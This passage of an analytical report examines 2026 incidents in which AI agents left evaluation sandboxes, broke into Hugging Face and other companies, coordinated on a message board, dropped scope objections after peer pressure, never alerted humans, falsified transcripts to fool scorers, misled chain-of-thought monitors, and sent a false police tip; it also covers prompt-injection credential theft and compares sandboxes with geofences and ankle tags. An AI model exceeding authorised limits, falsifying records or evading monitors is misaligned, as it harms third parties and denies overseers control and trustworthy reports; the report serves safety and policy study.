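The attack was a deliberate defeat of the agents' limits rather than an accidental breach, because many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

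An agent could drop its objections after a message from another agent. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But some agents refused to take part. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the proposer dropped it.

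No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others concluded that they had no way to do it, although they hadn't looked for one.

Agents also falsified records of their own actions. They developed a form of spoofing in which a transcript showed one command while the system ran another. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, such as replacing a harmless word in an output. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The researchers couldn't rule out subtler changes, since a successful falsification would be hard to see.

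According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the tampering the company observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. It matters because anyone investigating or monitoring an agent depends on an accurate record.

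### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. These are the main ones in its technical report and summary:

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July security incident did not know how significant this was |
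| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network; staff traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity crashed the package server, and staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
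| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and connected its agents to the attack the next day |

Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI linked the agents to the activity at Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after agents first ran commands there and eight weeks after its staff first saw agents online. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and reused keys that earlier agents had left on the package server.

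Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its engineers tried to analyse the intrusion with OpenAI's models, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the attempt, so they used a Chinese model instead, according to Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*.

### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents, but it wasn't using it in these evaluations. The system used other AI models to scan a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, for signs of misconduct. It covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had deployed by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

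That estimate is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors after this incident, specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the test is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar incident. The agents had also been online for about three days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a warning one day before the break-in could still have come after they left the sandbox. An alert also helps only if someone stops the test. On 27 June staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the evaluation and let the evaluation continue.

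OpenAI had also removed the safeguards that its customers' agents run with. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and software used in its public products cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI couldn't have turned on every safeguard, because its classifiers for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged the test itself.

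OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, restricted network access from its sandboxes and removed the package server from that environment. By 25 July it had shut down the research model and stopped training it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

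### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

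In each case the model was working alone on an exercise built by the same outside company, Irregular. It had to find a flag on a fictional organisation's computer. The prompt told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything. These are the four incidents, with details from Anthropic's July report and from Anthropic's fuller assessment in September:

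| Model | What it reached | How its reasoning treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The database of a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package it had published, and then a security company's database | Repeatedly concluded that the internet was simulated |
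| An internal research model | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded at first that it was on a copy of the internet, then that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties, after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in the July report straight away, and neither had detected the activity. The public registry that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it automatically after about an hour, but Anthropic only learned of the incident from its own review. The April intrusion had gone undiscovered for about three months and the January one for about seven.

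In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that would have required them to stop, and had pursued the task recklessly.

Much of the evidence for this came from rerunning the models from selected points in the transcripts and changing what they saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to judge them real. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It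 later decided that its surroundings were fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

The reruns also weakened the July report's most encouraging result, that the internal research model had stopped on its own when it recognised a real target. Anthropic had cautiously suggested that newer models might behave better. But in most of the reruns the same model continued its attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

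Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's agents mostly wrote that they were breaking the rules, which makes violations easy for a monitor to detect. But a monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can miss violations when that reasoning starts from a false premise.

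Anthropic has since added monitors that block escape attempts as they happen, and has set conditions that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It also paused outside testing of such models and, briefly, its in-house tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). METR agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks.

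### Cases where the agent had permission to be online

Agents also crossed limits other than sandboxes. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The limit in that test was on what the model was allowed to do online.

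In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases like this, from both evaluations and its staff's use of Claude, and sorted them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

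In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the department was Philadelphia's, that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police heard about the incident after a two-month delay, which they called "unacceptable". No technical barrier would have stopped the model, because a public tip form is meant to accept messages from anyone.

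Anthropic notified the agencies and the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

Much less is publicly known about the incidents at Meta and Google. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

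### Deliberate crossing, open doors and misread evidence

The OpenAI agents deliberately broke through a working barrier, while a misconfiguration let Anthropic's four models through. Once online, Mythos 5 discounted evidence that the internet was real. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but wrongly concluded, with almost no checking, that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues to the transcripts that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

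Anthropic argues that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably true, but correct isolation would not have made the models less likely to attempt attacks. Anthropic tested this tendency in simulations. In a copy of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so about 30% of the time. In ordinary programming tasks that a model could complete only by leaving its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to leave 59% of the time, Opus 5 tried 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never tried.

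Another simulation supports OpenAI's view that its training contributed to the attack. Anthropic built a simplified version of the route to Hugging Face, including a message board. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. These simulations may not predict how the models would act on real systems. In the copy of the misconfigured exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

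### Why there is no general breach rate

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the exact number is not public. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.8% of 90,000. These percentages apply only to an unusual test, in which OpenAI had turned off ordinary safeguards, at least a fifth of the tasks may have been impossible, and some agents could work far longer than its products allow.

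The agents also influenced one another, so the incident is statistically closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. If there were 35,000 agents and each had decided independently, the 2% attack rate would have a margin of error of only about 0.15 percentage points. But most of the attackers joined after finding a message board that one agent had started, and used credentials that another had found. A repeat of the same test might have produced no attack if those two agents had done something else, or a larger attack if the coordinators had kept running after 12 July.

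Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower because it includes a vast number of transcripts in which the model had no internet access or wasn't trying to hack anything, so it isn't evidence that the models were safer. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had instructions to attack, an open connection and no reachable target. The simulations suggest the rate in that situation could be high.

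Nobody can estimate the number of undiscovered cases either. Anthropic found its incidents because another company's disclosure led it to look.

### Limits of the investigations

Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded OpenAI's response to the warnings, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the later attack on its own systems. They couldn't run the research model that was mainly responsible. They took no payment, but they relied on OpenAI for data and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

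A bigger problem was that most transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so the researchers used AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One analysis did not make clear that an agent had deliberately disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The main counts are fairly reliable because they rest on a copy of the message board and on transcripts covering over 90% of activity there, but the findings about motives and deception are less so.

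OpenAI's report covers a longer period and explains what staff did, but the company was investigating itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap by reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

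Anthropic also investigated itself. Its July explanation shows the risk of accepting a model's stated reasons. The September assessment used more methods, but the evidence from inside the models was weak, and Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in Mythos 5's training.

### Legal and regulatory responses

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The warnings in May, June and July are likely to matter to that argument, since OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI could reply that the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, although its staff had known since May that agents were getting out.

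In Washington, the October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS.

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters carried on 4 December. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

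It isn't clear that these powers cover the incidents. The EU's AI Act has a research exemption that some lawyers argue puts this kind of testing outside the law, The Next Web reported in October. Europe's reporting rules may also not apply to the research model that carried out most of the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI never intended to release that model, but its agents still broke into another company's systems.

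## Which lessons carry over to sandboxes and deployment limits

In the early 1970s, computer scientists worked out conditions for containing untrusted software. The same conditions apply to drone geofences and ankle monitors, so they offer a way to compare all three.

### Anderson's conditions and Lampson's problem

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of experts how to do this safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that existing systems could contain accidents but not attacks, because their designers had assumed that nobody would attack them. The panel recommended a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks everything a program tries to use against a list of what its user is allowed to use. The monitor must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to test thoroughly.

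In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anything except the program that called it. The safest rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered this "quite impractical" because programs need services such as file storage. He proposed a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too.

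OpenAI's package server broke this rule, because it was neither trustworthy nor confined. Lampson also warned that storage can carry messages, and that there is probably no rigorous way to find every hidden channel in a fairly complex system. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes for each other in files on the server. OpenAI reported that after it rebuilt the server in July, agents put their messages in directory names instead.

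This is how the panel's three conditions apply to each boundary:

| Condition | Drone geofence | Ankle tag | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Only if the drone has a position and up-to-date map data | Only while the tag is charged and on the leg | Only if every route out passes through it, including shared services |
| Safe from tampering | No, the owner can alter the firmware | No, the wearer can cut the strap | Possible, if it runs where the agent has no access |
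| Small enough to test thoroughly | Hard, because it relies on satellite signals, firmware and a large map | Hard, because it relies on satellites, mobile networks and staff | Possible for a short list of permitted connections, much harder for a package server |

The people restricted by a consumer drone's geofence or an ankle monitor have the device in their possession, so they can tamper with it. A developer can make tampering much harder for an AI agent by enforcing its limits on a separate machine. The agent may still be able to compromise that machine, as OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator access to the package server that was supposed to limit what they could reach.

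### Earlier comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of drone geofences, ankle tags and sandboxes for AI agents. *Monitoring and Intervention* (2017) is the closest work on tagging. It presents a formal theory of monitoring, with curfew tags and remote alcohol monitors as examples, but doesn't cover AI agents.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), from the University of California, Irvine, reports the closest experiment. AI models flew drones through a server that treats the model as untrusted. The server checks every command against its own geofence before passing it to the aircraft, and the model cannot override the result. In 110 simulated trials, the researchers told a model to fly to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. The model declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server rejected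 it every time.

This is good evidence that a boundary outside the agent's reach can stop an agent that is willing to cross it. It is much weaker evidence about an agent that attacks the boundary itself, because the models were trying to fly the drone, not break into the server. The server also doesn't receive commands that reach the aircraft by another route, and it relies on the drone's reported position, so a spoofed satellite signal could defeat it.

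### An instruction to stay in scope works like a warning

Drone pilots and AI agents have both crossed limits they knew about. Pilots in Tampa kept flying after a warning, and many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope before attacking it.

The Irvine experiment tested a warning and a hard block on the same models. The researchers planted text in the model's input telling it to climb to 5,000 metres, cut the drone's motors and erase the flight logs. The server always blocked the climb. When the model tried to cut the motors, the server sent it an "are you sure?" message containing a one-time code, and carried out the command if the model returned the code. One model, Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off, returned the code in all ten of its trials, so the confirmation step failed to stop the command. Nothing crashed, because the simulated drone was on the ground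 with its motors already off.

An instruction is even weaker when the harmful request seems to come from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped this, since a human contractor would probably have followed the same instructions.

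Small failure rates also add up over repeated attempts. On one test of hidden malicious instructions, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. If 100 attacks each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

*1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%*

The measured rate after 100 attempts was 5–6%, which is lower but still about 50 times the rate for one attempt.

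Instructions still help, as OpenAI found when it tested its agents with the instructions and software from its public products. A warning can keep an agent from straying by mistake, but it is a poor safeguard against a rare breach that would do serious damage.

### Authorised openings need as much scrutiny as the wall

This has also happened in both fields. DJI switched off temporary flight restrictions for everyone because the unlocking system had a fault, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a server meant to supply software.

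Anthropic had a similar failure in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to run. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could supply Claude with an attacker's access key and instructions to upload the user's documents to the attacker's account. The sandbox let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's address. Anthropic now treats each permitted address as a "capability grant", because allowing an address allows everything an agent can do there.

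The same is true of an approved absence from house arrest. The tag's schedule can show that the wearer is allowed out at 3 p.m., but not that the wearer is at the dentist. The supervising agency would have to call the dentist to confirm that. Anthropic was able to close its opening by checking more than the destination, using a filter that now accepts only requests that carry the access token issued for that session.

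Shared services need particular care because an agent that breaks into a shared server can let other agents out, whereas one ankle-monitor wearer's trip to the dentist doesn't release other wearers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends minimising the mechanisms that users share. When OpenAI cleaned up its package server, it disabled 311 areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. One agent had also replaced a trusted piece of software on the server with its own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run it.

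Leaving an opening out of a sandbox is easier than securing it. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, called the sandbox's access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary", according to The Stack. OpenAI later removed the package server, which suggests that it wasn't needed but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had also stopped the tests that were using it.

### Treating a lost signal as a breach until someone explains it

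Real cases support this lesson for ankle monitors. The Chicago defendant accused of killing a police officer had been untracked for about seven weeks after his monitor's battery died. Applying the lesson to AI agents is an inference, since none of the published incidents is known to have started with a monitor that stopped reporting.

Software designers have a similar principle called fail-safe defaults, under which the "default should be lack of access" (*Protection of Information*). The Irvine server applies this principle to drones. If a drone's position data is out of date, the server refuses commands that would start the drone moving but still accepts a command to land. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, applies the principle to human approval. In its example, an agent must wait for a manager to approve any large purchase, and the system rejects the purchase if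 the manager doesn't answer in time.

The rule may suit agents better than people. Tags lose their signal so often that treating every loss as a breach would mean arresting people over flat batteries. Pausing an agent usually just wastes some computing time and delays a task. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records could damage the records, so its designers need to choose a safe stopping point in advance, much as a drone needs somewhere to land.

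Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. Claude Cowork first ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This protected the user's files but also kept companies' security software from monitoring the agent's activity. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### An alarm is worth only the response behind it

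In both fields, staff received alarms but didn't stop the breach. In Chicago, no one acted on curfew alerts before the train attack. At OpenAI, staff traced an alert on 27 June to the right test and let it continue.

Rules that require a faster response help only if staff can act before an agent does its damage. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for up to an hour after detection. The July agents took up to 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a response within an hour could still have prevented much of the damage. It would be far too slow to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a database.

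*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing such irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if they could cause unacceptable harm. It warns that human overseers can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. One way to make the overseers' job easier is to hold only the risky action and any steps that depend on it, while the agent continues with the rest.

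An ankle tag can't stop its wearer from acting, but Anthropic says its newer monitor blocks an agent's action and ends the task before alerting anyone.

### Breach rates need a definition and a denominator

In both fields, a reported rate depends on what is counted. South Korea's rate of damaged tags depends on which cases count as damage, and Anthropic's incident rate depends on which runs are in the denominator.

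The Irvine study shows how much the choice of denominator can matter, even in a controlled experiment. "No breaches in 110 trials" is a result for the model and the geofence together, and only 62 attempts tested the geofence itself. If those attempts were independent, a geofence that failed nearly 5% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of stopping them all. A deterministic check is probably much more reliable than that, but the trials repeated one mission, so they provide little evidence about unusual commands.

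It also matters who counts the failures. Of the 1,037 scored flights in the study, 124 (12%) failed, and the models reported 62 of those failures as successes. Anyone relying on the models' reports would have missed half the failures and calculated a failure rate of about 6%.

The security company CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* says that none of its offensive agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven independent layers of control. This would be stronger evidence if CrowdStrike also gave the number of attempts and its method for detecting an escape. Anderson made a related point about teams the military hired to break into its computers. They could show that a system had a flaw by breaking in, but if they failed, its security was still unknown.

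### Agents can copy themselves past a weakness

The comparison breaks down most clearly on scale. A tagged person who finds a way round the system is still one person, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is:

*1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%*

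Only about one agent would be expected to find the flaw on its own, but with a message board, all 1,200 could use it within minutes. Copies of one model probably think too much alike for their chances of finding it to be independent, so the 70% estimate may be too high. But that similarity also makes a trick that works for one copy likely to work for the others.

Drone owners, like AI agents, have shared their discoveries by posting modified firmware online, but each owner still has to install it. OpenAI's agents only had to read a message, and the keys that earlier ones had left on the server were still useful to later agents.

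Agents are also more persistent. OpenAI found that they could become more likely to join the message board or the attack as their tasks got harder and they spent longer reasoning. A limit on working time might therefore prevent some breaches, but also some legitimate work. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues that developers should also reassess a long task whenever the agent gains a new ability. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports Alabi's view that OpenAI relied on a single assessment at the start. A court that tags a defendant makes a similar one-time judgment, but a defendant doesn't usually gain new abilities while being monitored, as an agent does when it obtains administrator access during a task.

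### Penalties may not deter an agent

Ankle monitors may reduce crime by deterring their wearers, but it isn't clear what would deter an agent. A wearer has to live with a prison sentence, whereas an agent's run may end within hours. A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this changes what the model tends to do rather than deterring it, and the model may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour.

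The OpenAI incident is discouraging because the agents expected a scorer to catch them cheating, and many responded by looking for ways to fool it. Someone wearing an ankle monitor might similarly respond to a curfew by buying a jammer. But a single incident, driven mainly by one unusually persistent model, doesn't show that penalties never work.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that monitoring may change how agents behave, though the research it cites for this is about people. If monitoring also affects AI agents, an agent that behaves well only when it expects to be watched would look safer in a test than it is in use.

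Penalties can still influence the people responsible. A fine can deter a drone's pilot, though not the drone itself, and regulators and courts can likewise penalise the company that runs an agent. Whether this makes agents safer depends on how the company responds.

### Agents are easier to stop and study

Other differences make agents easier to contain. A developer can pause an agent without getting a warrant or sending police to find it. A sandbox can also be much stronger than a tag, because nobody has to rescue an agent from it, whereas rescuers may need to cut a tag's strap. The main limit on a sandbox's strength is how much the agent needs to access to do its job.

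Researchers can also rerun an agent from the moment before a breach, as Anthropic did after its incidents, but they can't rerun a defendant's evening with a faster alert or a stronger strap. Measuring the effect of an ankle monitor takes hundreds of people and months or years, and the way the wearers were chosen may still skew the results. A developer can run one agent a hundred times with a safeguard and a hundred times without it, though the agent may behave differently outside the test.

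Developers can also keep far more detailed logs than an ankle tag, which records little more than where the wearer was. They can record every command an agent gives and the reasoning it writes beforehand. This advantage depends on preventing the agent from changing the log, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that agents be unable to alter audit records or the credentials that enforce their limits. The Irvine researchers followed a similar rule, judging each flight from records that the model could not change.

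Detailed logs also take a long time to read, so the outside investigators at OpenAI had to rely on AI agents to analyse them. An agency that gets too many ankle monitor alerts has the same problem, although its alerts contain much less information.

Pausing has limits too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdowns and attempts to undo an agent's work may fail, particularly when its actions are irreversible. Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have returned the private code they had already downloaded.

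### What developers and official bodies have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have made or announced several changes that address these weaknesses. Some of Anthropic's predate the summer's disclosures:

| Change | Developer | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk code runs in virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the wider computing cluster | OpenAI | One flaw could open a way out |
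| New controls to stop a task from changing its own network limits | OpenAI | Tampering |
| High-risk tasks can't reach the internet directly or through another service | OpenAI | Unsafe authorised openings |
| Tools to halt every test of a given type at once, still in development | OpenAI | Slow response |
| Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default | Anthropic | Users approving requests without reading them |
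| A monitor blocks dangerous actions as they happen | Anthropic | Alarms that arrive too late |

The Claude Code sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, according to Anthropic. Users had been approving about 93% of them. That rate fits Anthropic's warning about approval fatigue, though users weren't necessarily careless, since most requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also advises stronger isolation for users who can't judge an agent's commands. An office worker usually won't spot a dangerous command that a programmer might catch.

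OpenAI's separate layers will help most if they don't share a weakness. Suppose each of two layers misses one attack in ten. One attack in 100 gets through both if they fail independently, but one in ten may still get through if both depend on the same flawed server. Anthropic found that its custom-built parts failed while widely used isolation software held up, so adding more custom layers isn't necessarily safer.

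Governments have mostly issued guidance. Australia's cyber security agency led six agencies, including its American and British counterparts, in publishing advice on adopting AI agents. The US standards agency, NIST, has a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. The project could help with shared credentials like those on OpenAI's package server, which make it harder to tell which agent did what.

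The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee such a system while it is in use and override or reverse its output. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that human oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

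### Whether stronger containment is enough

Security specialists tend to see the 2026 incidents as failures of ordinary precautions. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he argues that well-known security practices still decide the outcome. The Anthropic incidents support this view, because properly isolating the tests would have prevented them all.

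Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, thinks containment alone is a "losing battle". She told Axios that agents will be much more capable within six months, and that if they have the same motives they will keep looking for holes. In this view, developers also have to change what agents are trying to do. The Stack cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that the way it trains models could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. If the training did contribute, better sandboxes would not remove that cause.

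Part of the disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders will gain more from better AI. An agent that can find unknown flaws can also help to fix them, and OpenAI is using its own models to test its sandboxes continuously. But an agent may need only one serious flaw that the defenders missed. In a loose parallel, wearers still cut through every version of South Korea's reinforced straps, although few did so in any year. A low success rate is much less reassuring when one successful agent can let in hundreds of others.

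How much a sandbox can prevent also depends on the agent's job. An agent in a hacking test with a fictional target usually doesn't need the internet, so near-total isolation is practical and should prevent most of the harm even if the agent has bad motives. An agent that answers a company's email has to contact real people, and a sandbox can't easily distinguish a false message from a legitimate one, so safety has to depend partly on the agent's own judgment.

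Better judgment can't replace containment either. In the phishing exercise, Claude followed what looked like an ordinary request from its user. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting what an agent can reach first, then training it to behave well within those limits. OpenAI is also working on both. It is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and its graders now reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Rewarding agents for stopping might have helped in July, when many of them were stuck on tasks that may have been impossible.

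Cotra wants common rules enforced on every developer. OpenAI says its own pause in training caused significant cost and delay. A company that takes such precautions alone could fall behind one that doesn't, which gives each company a reason to take fewer precautions than it thinks are needed.
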